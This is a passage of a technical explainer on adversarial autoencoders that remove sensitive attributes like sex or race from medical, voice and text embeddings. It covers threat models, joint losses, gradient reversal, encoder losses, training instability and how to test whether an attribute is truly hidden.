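# Adversarial autoencoders that hide sensitive attributes, and whether they protect every group

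## What a learned representation gives away, and to whom

A representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as a photograph, a voice recording or a patient's record. Other software then uses the list instead of the original. Representations are compact, and one list can serve many tasks, so organisations store and share them. They also tend to contain information about people that nobody meant to include, such as sex, age, race or state of health. Such a fact is called a sensitive attribute if the representation should not reveal it. In privacy research, an adversarial autoencoder is a network that learns to keep most of the input recoverable from the representation while preventing a classifier trained alongside it from predicting the sensitive attribute.

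A hospital may want to help outside researchers detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest radiographs without sending them the images. It can run each image through a public network and send the resulting numbers instead. In *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) published such representations for a large collection of radiographs from a Boston hospital, with 4,096 numbers for each image. Researchers can train classifiers on these representations without special hardware, and the classifiers perform on par with those trained on the images.

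The recipients get more than the diagnosis, even without the pictures. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) used two foundation models (large networks trained on broad data for reuse across tasks) to compute representations for the same Boston collection and for a second one. From these, ordinary classifiers could reliably infer the patients' age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance. Speech technology has the same problem. When a phone sends a voice embedding to a server to check who is speaking, the embedding usually also contains information about the speaker's age, sex, physical state, education and ethnicity, according to Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*.

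### Encoders, decoders and classifiers

An encoder is a network that turns an input X into a representation R, and a decoder produces an approximate copy of X from R. Together they form an autoencoder, which is usually trained to minimize the squared difference between the input and the copy. R normally has far fewer numbers than X, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the input. Nothing in this objective separates private information from the rest. If sex affects the shape of the chest, for example, a representation that encodes sex gives a better copy of a chest radiograph.

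The encoder of a variational autoencoder computes a mean and a spread for each number in R, then draws the number at random from the distribution they define. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as these distributions move away from a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is often a bell curve. Together, the noise and the penalty limit the total information R can carry about X, but they do not target any particular attribute for removal.

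Training any of these networks means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The weights start at random values. For a small batch of examples, the computer calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and then the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

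A classifier is a network or simpler model that takes R and outputs a score for a label, which may be the task label Y, such as pneumothorax, or the sensitive attribute S. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in R. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, passes them through at least one intermediate layer and can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. The adversary and the attacker are both classifiers for S. The adversary takes part in training the encoder, which learns to make the adversary fail. The attacker is trained separately after the encoder is finished, and privacy depends on how well it predicts S.

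Raw accuracy is a poor guide to that success. In OASIS-2, a collection of brain scans from 150 people, 58.7% of the subjects are women, so a program that always answers "female" is right for 58.7% of them. If 95% of people share an attribute, the same method scores 95%. The chance level is the score of a guess that ignores the representation, and it depends on how common the attribute is in the people tested. Researchers often remove this dependence by weighting or sampling the groups equally, which makes the chance level 0.5 for two groups. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested on equal numbers of patients from five recorded race categories, so chance was 0.20.

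Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a score ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 however common the attribute is, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (Liao and Voldman, 2024) reports AUCs of up to 0.851 for sex, 0.869 for age and 0.810 for self-reported race, predicted from hospital measurements over time and from representations that models had learned from them.

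### Who can see it and what they need

The hospital example has a custodian, who holds the images and releases R, and an honest recipient, who uses R to detect pneumothorax. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a recipient who tries to learn from R whether a patient has a chest tube. That would disclose past invasive treatment, which goes beyond the diagnosis the hospital agreed to share.

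Recipients of this kind can get representations without breaking into anything. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) points out that companies running recommender systems frequently share representations of users and items with outside service providers. Liu and colleagues describe systems that summarise clinical notes with a language model and keep vectors from the process in caches, logs or search indexes. An analyst or auditor may have access to those vectors without permission to read the notes. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) assumes a leak through similar places, including storage, logs and the traces a model leaves while running. In the phone example, the service receives the voice embedding, and so does anyone who intercepts it on the way.

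A list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers means little by itself. To train an attacker, an outsider needs examples in which both R and S are known, and there are two main ways to get them.

The first relies on a public encoder. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on brain scans in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*. The outsider collects other scans labelled with the patient's sex, runs them through the same encoder as the data holder, trains a classifier on the results and applies it to the released representations. This requires neither names nor a second scan of the same patient. Bajar and colleagues tested five public encoders, none trained on sex labels, and kept all of each person's scans in either the training set or the test set. For the encoder that revealed sex most clearly, balanced accuracy reached 90.9% on OASIS-2 and 95.5%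 on MIRIAD. Where the original inputs are hard to get, substitutes may be enough. *Encoded but Exposed* notes that public film datasets can stand in for the plot summaries that a streaming company fed to its encoder.

The second way uses labels for some of the released representations, and it works even if the custodian keeps the encoder secret. In the case He and colleagues describe, a hospital in a joint study knows from its own records which of its patients have chest tubes. It trains an attacker model on its own patients' representations and applies it to everyone else's.

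In the Boston release, each representation carries an image identifier that links it to the rest of the hospital's research database, so an approved user can easily look up many facts about the patient to use as labels. Access is restricted to credentialed users who sign an agreement. But Sellergren and colleagues note that classifiers built on these representations can be applied directly to representations that the same model makes from other radiographs. An attribute classifier built on the Boston data could therefore be used on another hospital's data without any change in format, though its accuracy might differ because the patients and equipment differ.

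The defender needs labels too. An adversary can only learn to predict an attribute that somebody has recorded, so adversarial training offers no direct protection for facts missing from the custodian's files.

An attacker can score well at predicting a sensitive attribute S even when the representation R did not reveal it. For example, doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about whether the patient has a tube. Guessing S from the task label alone is called imputation. Leakage is the extra success that comes from having R, so a sound test has to subtract the success possible without R.

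### Why deleting the column does not help

Deleting the sensitive field before training does not hide S, because any other variable that depends on S still carries information about it. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) explains this problem and introduced the adversarial method for fairness and privacy together.

Weak hints add up quickly. Suppose a patient's record has no sex field, but five other fields each show a value twice as common among women as among men. If half of the patients are women, and the fields vary independently within each sex, the odds that this patient is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or about 97%. Real fields carry overlapping information, so the gain is usually smaller, but real records also have many more than five fields.

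Images have no demographic column to delete, and people are poor judges of what demographic information they contain. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging (2024)*, three board-certified radiologists tried to infer sex, age and race from 480 chest radiographs. A foundation model trained without demographic labels encoded these attributes more clearly than the radiologists could read them. Similarly, Liu and colleagues left the race field out of all the text they gave their language model, but classifiers still recovered recorded race from its internal vectors.

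Deleting parts of the representation afterwards does little better. Santos and colleagues ranked the numbers in each representation by how much they helped predict an attribute, removed up to half of them, starting with the most informative, and retrained the classifier. The AUC for sex fell by less than 0.01. The information was spread redundantly across the representation, which is a good reason to change the encoder.

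### Four aims that need different tests

Hiding an attribute is one of several protections that people may want from a representation, and success at one says little about the others.

| Aim | What has to be prevented | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an attribute | An outsider infers S from R | Score of a newly trained attacker, compared with chance |
| Hiding identity | An outsider matches R to another record of the same person | Share of records whose closest match belongs to the same person |
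| Hiding membership | An outsider learns that a person's record was in the training data | AUC for telling training records from others |
| Fair decisions | Decisions that rely on R disadvantage a group | Difference between groups in decisions or errors |

Bajar and colleagues tested how much encoders reveal about identity and sex from the same brain scans, and found that an encoder can reveal a lot about one and less about the other. With AnatCL, the closest match to a scan came from the same person 92% of the time on OASIS-2 and 99% on MIRIAD, the highest rates of the five encoders. AnatCL also revealed sex least, with balanced accuracy below 70% on both datasets. SAM-Med3D had the lowest matching rate on OASIS-2, 14%, but revealed sex with 86% balanced accuracy. The voice system in *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics* (2023) is designed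 to remove the speaker's gender but still recognise the speaker.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on fixed representations of chest radiographs and tested whether an outsider could tell which patients had been in the training set. Erasing the demographic information that a linear classifier could read did not make this any harder. The type of classifier trained on the representations mattered far more. With one encoder, the AUC for detecting membership in the training set was 0.694 for a linear classifier and 0.907 for an MLP, although both did about equally well at diagnosis.

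European data protection guidance draws some of the same distinctions. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) issued draft guidelines on anonymisation that name three criteria for anonymous data: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains No Inference as a requirement that nobody can deduce specific and meaningful personal information about individuals. Removing one attribute from a representation helps meet No Inference for that attribute, but a release could still fail No Linkage.

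Fairness is the aim most often confused with privacy, because the same training method is used for both. Edwards and Storkey used it to predict income and hospital readmission without regard to sex or race, and then to remove surnames from pictures of faces. They measured fairness by statistical parity, which requires a decision Ŷ to be positive equally often in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0). Any decision rule based on R could also be used to guess S, so if no possible attacker can guess S from R better than chance, no such rule can favour one group.

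The reverse does not hold, because a rule may approve both groups at the same rate while the representation behind it contains everyone's sex in a form that a recipient of R could read. Equal approval rates also allow unequal errors. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and a system flags 15% of each. It must miss at least a quarter of the sick people in the first group. In the second, it may find every sick person, but it will flag at least five healthy people for every hundred members. A privacy test therefore needs the strongest available attacker, run on the representation itself, and a fairness test needs the decisions and errors for each group. Both tests were useful in Askari and Golnari's study, where the erasure that did nothing for membership privacy narrowed the gaps between age groups in missed diagnoses.

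Developers still tend to present privacy and reduced bias together. *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms* (Lynch, 2026) describes an adversarially trained variational autoencoder from the University of Kansas that should let hospitals share heart recordings while revealing less about patients' age and sex. The article adds that the system could reduce bias in care, but the measure its lead researcher cites against bias is a balanced sample of patients, which is a separate step from hiding attributes.

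### Two meanings of "adversarial autoencoder"

The name "adversarial autoencoder" causes confusion because *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani et al., 2015) introduced it for a method that does not hide any attribute. The adversary in that method receives either a representation from the encoder or a random draw from a prior the designer chose, and it learns to tell which it received. The encoder learns to fool the adversary, so the representations of all the training data, taken together, come to follow the prior. The purpose is to generate new data. After training, the decoder can turn a random draw from the prior into a plausible image.

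In both methods a classifier learns to separate two collections of representations while the encoder learns to make them look alike. Makhzani and colleagues compare real representations with random draws, while Edwards and Storkey compare the representations of people with S = 0 and people with S = 1. Matching random draws does not necessarily hide a sensitive attribute. If a representation is a single number, with all women in the left half of a bell curve centred at zero and all men in the right half, the values together follow the bell curve exactly. The adversary of Makhzani and colleagues then cannot tell them from random draws, yet anyone can read a person's sex from the sign of the number. One of their variants also gives the adversary the labels of handwritten digits so that each digit gets its own cluster in the representation, which makes the label easier to read.

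Papers on hiding attributes use several names for the second method. Edwards and Storkey use the terms censored representations and adversarial learned fair representations, and Noé and colleagues use adversarial autoencoding. The 2023 voice paper abbreviates its gender-hiding network to AAE, the same abbreviation Makhzani and colleagues use for theirs.

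## How an autoencoder is trained against an attribute classifier

Edwards and Storkey combined four neural networks to hide a sensitive attribute. Two of them, the encoder and the decoder, form an autoencoder. The encoder turns the input X into a representation R, and the decoder uses R to produce X̂, a copy of X. The other two networks, the task predictor and the adversary, also take R as input. The task predictor outputs Ŷ, a probability that the task label Y is 1, and the adversary outputs Ŝ, a probability that the sensitive attribute S is 1. In their census experiment, X was a record with 102 fields, Y was whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and S was the person's sex.

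### One loss with three weights

A single number, the joint loss, ties the four networks together:

L = α·C + β·D + γ·E

C is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between X and X̂, summed over the fields and averaged over people. E is the task error, which is the predictor's log-loss. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each person's true label, averaged over people. A probability of 0.9 for the true label gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605. D measures how strongly R depends on S. It is the adversary's log-loss with the sign reversed, so it never exceeds zero, and it rises towards zero as the adversary improves.

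The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ before training. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the encoder, decoder and predictor together, and φ for those of the adversary. Training looks for the θ that makes L as small as possible when φ makes it as large as possible:

min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ)

Only D depends on φ, so raising L through φ makes the adversary better at predicting S. Lowering L through θ keeps X recoverable and Y predictable while making S harder for the adversary to predict.

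A custodian with no particular task in mind can set γ to zero, and one who will never reuse the representation for a second task can set α to zero. Only E needs task labels, so records without them can still contribute to C and D. But α and γ cannot both be zero, because an encoder that outputs the same R for everybody hides S perfectly, and D does not penalize it. C and E rule it out because a constant R is useless for rebuilding X or predicting Y.

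A small example shows how the weights decide the outcome. Suppose α is 1, there is no task, and S is a balanced binary attribute. The current encoder has a reconstruction error of 0.10, and the adversary gives each person's true attribute a probability of 0.9, so D = log 0.9 = −0.105. A different encoder would lower that probability to 0.5, giving D = −0.693, but would raise the reconstruction error to 0.30.

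| | C | D | L with β = 1 | L with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute visible | 0.10 | −0.105 | −0.005 | 0.090 |
| Attribute hidden | 0.30 | −0.693 | −0.393 | 0.231 |

Training lowers L, so it favours the encoder that hides the attribute when the weight β is 1 and the one that leaves it visible when β is 0.1. The two encoders have the same loss at β = 0.20 / 0.588, or about 0.34.

The right β therefore depends on the scale of C. If a developer averages the squared error over 100 fields instead of summing it, C falls by a factor of 100, and β has to fall by the same factor to keep the balance. Edwards and Storkey fixed α at 0.05 and drew 100 random settings for each model, with β between 0 and 50 and γ between 0 and 10. On the census data, raising β relative to γ narrowed the gap in positive predictions between men and women up to a point, after which further increases had little effect.

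Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, objects to setting the balance through β. Nobody knows in advance how reconstruction error trades against attribute dependence for a given dataset, no value of β guarantees a particular level of hiding, and a developer would struggle to justify the choice to the people affected. Knobbout proposes setting a hard limit on how well the attribute can be guessed, then minimizing reconstruction error within that limit. For example, the limit might be that a competent classifier must not guess sex from a loan application with more than 60% accuracy. Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, instead cap how far the output may differ from the original image and hide as much as the cap allows. A custodian with a legal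 duty to protect an attribute would find a limit on guessing easier to defend.

### Alternating updates

Ideally, a developer would train the adversary to its best possible performance after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered that unrealistic and let the two sides take turns, one batch of records each:

```
initialise θ and φ at random
turn ← adversary
repeat
    draw a random batch of records (X, Y, S)
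    R ← Enc(X);  X̂ ← Dec(R);  Ŷ ← Pred(R);  Ŝ ← Adv(R)
    L ← α·C(X, X̂) + β·D(S, Ŝ) + γ·E(Y, Ŷ)
    if turn = adversary
        φ ← φ + η · (gradient of L with respect to φ)
        turn ← encoder
    else
        θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L with respect to θ)
        turn ← adversary
until the time limit
```

Here η is the step size. The plus sign updates the adversary to increase L, and the minus sign updates the other three networks to decrease it. The pseudo-code in the original paper appears to swap the parameter sets in these two lines, computing a new θ from φ and a new φ from θ. That cannot work because the two sets belong to different networks, and the accompanying text describes the rule given here. The paper also uses α for both the step size and the weight on reconstruction.

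On the encoder's turn, the adversary stays fixed. The gradient of D passes backwards through the adversary to R, showing how each number in R would have to change for the adversary to do worse. It then continues into the encoder, whose parameters are updated to produce that change. D therefore trains the encoder to remove only the cues to S that the current adversary has found.

### Gradient reversal

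Developers can update all the networks at once, a shortcut that Liu and colleagues describe as widely used for making attributes less predictable. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it for a different problem, training a classifier on one collection of data to work on another. There, the attribute to hide was which collection an example came from.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets the developer train both in one ordinary step that reduces every loss, including the adversary's log-loss. The layer has no parameters. On the forward pass it gives R to the adversary unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number that plays the role of β. The adversary's parameters move to predict S better, while the encoder, which receives the gradient with its sign flipped, moves to make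 S harder to predict. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) points out that without the flip, training would make the groups more distinct in R, because that also lowers the adversary's loss.

Researchers disagree about whether gradient reversal works as well as training the networks in turns. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, note that taking turns gives more control over the balance between the networks, but they chose reversal because earlier work had found optimisation easier when both sides are updated together. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which trains classifiers on the internal representations of language models to defend them against misuse, reports that reversal worked less well than training the classifier and the main network in separate phases.

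The method comes from work on adapting classifiers to new data. In *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018) observe that this adaptation only requires hiding the data's source from a fairly simple adversary during training. Privacy, however, has to hold after training and against stronger classifiers.

### The ideal outcome

Mathematics can say what this training would achieve if the adversary were perfect. Fix the encoder and consider all the people who share one value r of the representation. Let q be the share of them with S = 1. The adversary sees the same r for all of them, so it has to give them all the same probability a. Their average contribution to D is

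q·log a + (1 − q)·log(1 − a)

The slope of this expression with respect to a is q/a − (1 − q)/(1 − a), which is zero exactly when a = q. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true share, P(S = 1 | R = r). Xie and colleagues prove this for attributes with any number of categories, as do Roy and Boddeti (2019) in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*.

For that adversary, D is the average of log P(S | R), which is the negative of the conditional entropy H(S|R). H(S|R) measures how much uncertainty about S remains for someone who knows R. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) states that H(S|R) is the lowest log-loss any classifier can reach when predicting S from R.

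The uncertainty about S before anyone sees R is H(S), which is 0.693 for a balanced binary attribute. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the amount that R tells about S:

I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S|R)

Putting these together gives

max over φ of D = −H(S|R) = I(R; S) − H(S)

H(S) depends on the people in the data, not on the encoder, so lowering the best adversary's D is the same as lowering the mutual information between S and R. That mutual information is zero only if S and R are independent, in which case no attacker can predict S from R better than by guessing.

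Real adversaries fall short of the best one, and their log-loss is then higher than H(S|R). Subtracting it from H(S) gives a figure no larger than the true mutual information:

H(S) − (log-loss of any adversary) ≤ I(R; S)

An adversary with a log-loss of 0.60 on a balanced attribute shows that R carries at least 0.093 nats about S (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The true amount could be as high as 0.693 nats, which would reveal S completely. A log-loss stuck at 0.693 is inconclusive, because R may contain no information about S or the adversary may be too simple to find it. The log-loss has to be measured on people outside the training data, because an adversary can memorise the people it learned from. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) traces part of the error in adversarial methods to adversaries that stop short of the minimum,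 and suggests training them for longer.

The weights matter even with a perfect adversary. Xie and colleagues distinguish cases by how S relates to the task. The direction of the light in a photograph has nothing to do with whose face it shows, so an encoder can remove the lighting and keep the identity without losing accuracy. Age and sex can help predict income or health, so a representation that hides them predicts less well, and the weight on D determines how much accuracy is lost.

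Reconstruction creates this conflict almost everywhere, because S usually helps to rebuild X. Noé and colleagues reduce the conflict by giving the decoder a separate input for sex, so that the encoder no longer has to store it. During training, this input is the probability of "female" from a pretrained classifier. A speaker who wants protection sets the input to 0.5 and releases the decoder's output. That output depends only on R and a constant, so it cannot reveal more about sex than R does. Xie and colleagues instead give S to the encoder so that it can correct for S, for example by brightening a picture labelled as dark. The custodian must then know S for everyone whose data it encodes.

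### Four ways to fool the adversary

Reversing the gradient rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong rather than uncertain, so the representation can still reveal the attribute. Suppose the attribute is binary and balanced, and the adversary is right about 20% of people but 80% sure of every answer. Its D is 0.2·log 0.8 + 0.8·log 0.2 = −1.332, below the −0.693 of pure guessing, so the joint loss favors this over perfect hiding. But swapping the adversary's answers makes them right for 80% of people and raises D to −0.500. The representation therefore reveals at least 0.193 of the attribute's 0.693 nats.

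Pittaluga and colleagues explain why this happens. An adversary can be confidently wrong only if the two groups still occupy different regions of the representation. It has swapped the labels of those regions, and a few more training steps correct the mistake. Noé and colleagues allow for this in their measurements. After protection, a sex classifier had an AUC of 0.492 on their training speakers, slightly below chance, and they reported their other privacy measures using whichever assignment of the labels revealed more.

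Researchers have therefore tried other losses for the encoder's turn, while still training the adversary in the usual way. Let p be the probability that the adversary gives to a person's true attribute. The adversary computes p from a score that can take any value, and p rises with the score. The table lists the size of each loss's derivative with respect to one person's score.

| Encoder's loss for a binary attribute | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
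|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient: log p | down 0.01 | down 0.10 | down 0.50 | down 0.90 |
| Inverted labels: −log(1 − p) | down 0.99 | down 0.90 | down 0.50 | down 0.10 |
| Maximum entropy: p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p) | down 0.05 | down 0.20 | none | up 0.20 |
| Opposite of the adversary's current guess | down 0.99 | down 0.90 | 0.50 either way | up 0.90 |

For a binary attribute, all four losses are lowest on average when R is independent of S, provided the adversary is always the best possible one. The choice of loss affects how training proceeds when the adversary is imperfect.

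The reversed gradient is weakest where the adversary predicts the attribute most easily and strongest where the adversary is already wrong. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* gives this as the likely reason for its poor results with gradient reversal.

With **inverted labels**, the encoder trains as if every person had the opposite attribute. This gives it a strong gradient when the classifier can easily identify the attribute. Noé and colleagues add this loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true attribute, to a reconstruction error based on the angle between the original and rebuilt voice vectors. *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics* uses the same loss and alternates between updating the classifier and the autoencoder.

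A training method that works on one kind of input may not work on another, as the second system shows. It used a newer type of voice embedding, and with inverted labels alone, a separate gender classifier still reached an AUC of 0.98 on the protected vectors. Adding random noise to R during training lowered the AUC to 0.55 but made speaker recognition worse. The equal error rate, at which the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often, rose from 1.1% on the original vectors to 8.1% after training with noise.

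Inverted labels also keep pushing p down after it has passed 0.5. Martinsson and colleagues showed this with two clouds of points in a plane, where S is the cloud a point belongs to. An encoder trained to make the adversary wrong moved the points into clear clusters on the opposite side of the adversary's dividing line, where a new classifier could separate them again. An encoder trained to maximize the adversary's entropy moved all the points towards the line. Inverting a label also has no clear meaning for an attribute with more than two values.

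**Maximum entropy.** Roy and Boddeti train the encoder to make the adversary's output as even as possible across the categories. In their example, a person belongs to the first of three categories. An adversary that outputs 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 gives the true category the same probability as one that outputs 0.33 for each, so a loss based only on the true category is the same for both. Entropy is lower for the uneven output, which carries more information about the category. Updating the encoder this way also requires no attribute labels, so it can learn from people whose S nobody recorded, as long as the adversary has labels for others.

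Roy and Boddeti also argue that if S is independent of the task, the best encoder makes a perfect adversary give every category the same probability. That holds only if the categories are equally common. If 5% of people have the attribute, the probabilities a perfect adversary assigns to it must average 5%, so it cannot give everyone 50%. Maximizing the adversary's entropy still pushes the encoder towards independence, but a developer should compare the adversary's output with the base rate rather than an even split.

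In a test on four clusters of points, a classifier trained after the encoder was finished recovered the hidden attribute with 63% accuracy when the encoder had been trained to maximise entropy, and 70% when it had been trained to minimise the probability of the true category. Maximum entropy also did better on photographs of faces, where Martinsson and colleagues found that it improved the balance between privacy and usefulness for both their own method and the one they compared it with.

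Some attributes have many categories, such as which of a thousand people a photograph shows. An adversary may be unsure among all of them on average and still tell a person apart from the few who look most similar. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) addresses this with **focal entropy**, which picks out the categories most similar to each input and puts most of the required confusion there. The paper's experiment with 100 types of object used the five most similar categories. Its text describes splitting the probability equally between the similar and dissimilar groups, but its formula gives each of the five a target of 0.19, or 95% in total, and shares the remaining 5% among the other 95.

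In that experiment, the focal version reached 82% accuracy on the task, against 71% for plain maximum entropy, while the hidden category was equally recoverable under both, at 16%. Klein and Nabi's results on smaller datasets provide little evidence about focal entropy, because there they set the number of similar categories equal to the total number, which reduces the method to plain maximum entropy. Any advantage on those datasets must come from other parts of the system, such as a second portion of the representation that absorbs private information and that the custodian discards after training. The comparison figures are also uncertain. On photographs of faces under different lighting, Klein and Nabi list 57% recovery of the light's direction for plain maximum entropy, where Roy and Boddeti had reported 40%. Focal entropy offers no benefit for a binary attribute such as recorded sex.

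Pittaluga and colleagues train the encoder towards whichever answer the adversary does not currently give, whether that answer is right or wrong. This always pushes the adversary's output back towards 0.5, and the push is strong from either side. They compared this loss with inverted labels on photographs of places, hiding whether a picture showed an army base while keeping airport terminals recognisable. With either loss, the adversary ended training within about two points of chance, but classifiers trained afterwards reached 84% with inverted labels and 65% with the new loss. The adversary's score during training was slightly lower with inverted labels, so judging by that score would have wrongly favoured them.

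### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training minimizes a fixed loss. In adversarial training, the encoder's loss changes whenever the adversary updates, so the two can keep adjusting to each other without converging. Roy and Boddeti demonstrated this with a game in which the encoder, adversary and predictor had one parameter each. With the predictor's parameter fixed at zero, reversing the likelihood made the encoder and adversary circle the solution, while maximum entropy brought them to it. With a slightly different adversary, however, both methods converged.

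The encoder can also collapse to a constant output. Pittaluga and colleagues saw this even though they required each number in the output to vary across images. Layers inside the encoder got stuck at fixed values and then received no gradient. Standard normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, helped only in part. Three quarters of the encoder's outputs still did not vary, because the encoder could satisfy the rescaling with the same pattern for every image. The researchers fixed this by normalising each position in the image separately across the batch, which forces different images to produce different values. A decoder partly protects against collapse, because a constant R makes the reconstruction error large, but a high enough β outweighs that error.

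Balancing the strength of the encoder and the adversary causes the most trouble. Edwards and Storkey found that an adversary that is too competent gives the encoder weak gradients, and one that is too incompetent gives uninformative ones. Knobbout explains the paradox, which also appears in the first row of the table above. When the adversary predicts the attribute poorly, its loss is high and the encoder takes a large step in a direction that means little, whereas an adversary that predicts well leads the encoder to take a small step in a useful direction. A powerful adversary makes this worse because it needs more batches to learn, and the encoder keeps changing before it catches up.

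Several adjustments aim to keep the sides matched:

- Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy exceeded 90% and the encoder's when it was below 60%. This sometimes improved the results.
- Pittaluga and colleagues gave the adversary 5,000 training steps before the encoder started, then lowered the encoder's step size at intervals so that the adversary could adapt faster and faster by comparison.
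- Klein and Nabi train the encoder for its useful purpose first and bring in the adversary afterwards.

Holding back the adversary leaves its log-loss further from H(S|R), as follows from the derivation above, so its failure is even weaker evidence about what R contains. Pittaluga and colleagues strengthen the adversary as training goes on, which fits the theory better.

Knobbout's dampening replaces fixed thresholds with a sliding scale. For each batch, let g be the accuracy of always guessing the more common attribute, and acc the adversary's accuracy. The dampening factor is

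δ = max(0, acc − g) / (1 − g)

If 60% of a batch are women and the adversary classifies 80% of the batch correctly, then δ = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. At δ = 0 the adversary does no better than guessing, so it has no effect on the encoder, which trains as part of an ordinary autoencoder while the adversary improves. Near δ = 1 the adversary has its full effect on the encoder and almost stops updating. Dampening also removes the encoder's reward for making the adversary do worse than chance, because an adversary that is right 20% of the time on a balanced batch has a δ of 0.

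In stacking, the developer freezes the trained encoder and trains a second one on its output, again against the adversary. The second encoder has no access to X, so it cannot restore any information about S that the first one removed. Each added encoder therefore cannot increase the mutual information with S, but it usually loses other information too, which makes reconstruction worse.

Knobbout tested both ideas on film reviews, using representations of 512 numbers. The sensitive attribute was whether a review was positive. Half the reviews were positive, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Knobbout trained each method for 30 passes through the data and ran each experiment ten times.

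| Method | Accuracy of a new MLP attacker |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder with no adversary | 81% |
| Edwards and Storkey's method, MLP adversary | 69% ± 12 |
| Edwards and Storkey's method, linear adversary | 65% ± 13 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 61% ± 4 |
| Dampening, two encoders | 54% ± 2 |
| Dampening, three encoders | 53% ± 3 |

The spread in the second and third rows reflects the instability of training. The same method on the same data sometimes hid the attribute fairly well and sometimes hardly at all. Training against the weaker, linear adversary also worked slightly better on average than training against the stronger one. Knobbout attributes this to the linear adversary learning quickly enough to give a useful signal on every turn.

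In a second test, the attribute to hide was whether a handwritten digit was an 8. One digit in ten was an 8, so always answering "no" gave 90% accuracy. Dampening with one encoder hid the attribute less well than the original method, since a new attacker reached 98% accuracy, compared with 95%. Only the stack of three encoders did better than the original, at 93%. Dampening made training steadier in the first test, but the improvement in the second came from removing the attribute repeatedly, which required a larger encoder and made the copy of the input less faithful.

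## What it takes to call an attribute hidden

Researchers call an attribute hidden based on very different findings. The table lists four criteria, ordered by how many ways of guessing the attribute they rule out. For each of the first three, the last column gives a case that meets that criterion but fails the next one.

| Criterion | Who has to do no better than a constant guess | Case that passes here and fails in the next row |
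|---|---|---|
| Adversary at chance | The classifier that took part in training | Tweets from which the adversary guessed race with 49% accuracy and a new classifier with 56% |
| New attacker at chance | A classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representation | A number that records only whether a person earns over $50,000 |
| Linear guardedness | Every linear predictor | A code that is +1 or −1 for one group and always 0 for the other |
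| Independence of R and S | Every attacker of any kind | None |

A new attacker may still do better than chance when an attribute is linearly guarded, because a nonlinear classifier can succeed where every linear predictor fails.

### One classifier at chance

An adversary's accuracy can fall to chance because the encoder has learned to evade that one classifier. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. Earlier researchers had inferred the race labels from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets as the adversary,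 reached 56.0%.

Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute leaked if someone can train a classifier that predicts it better than chance, and guarded if nobody can. An experiment can try only a few of the possible classifiers, so it can prove that an attribute is leaked but not that it is guarded.

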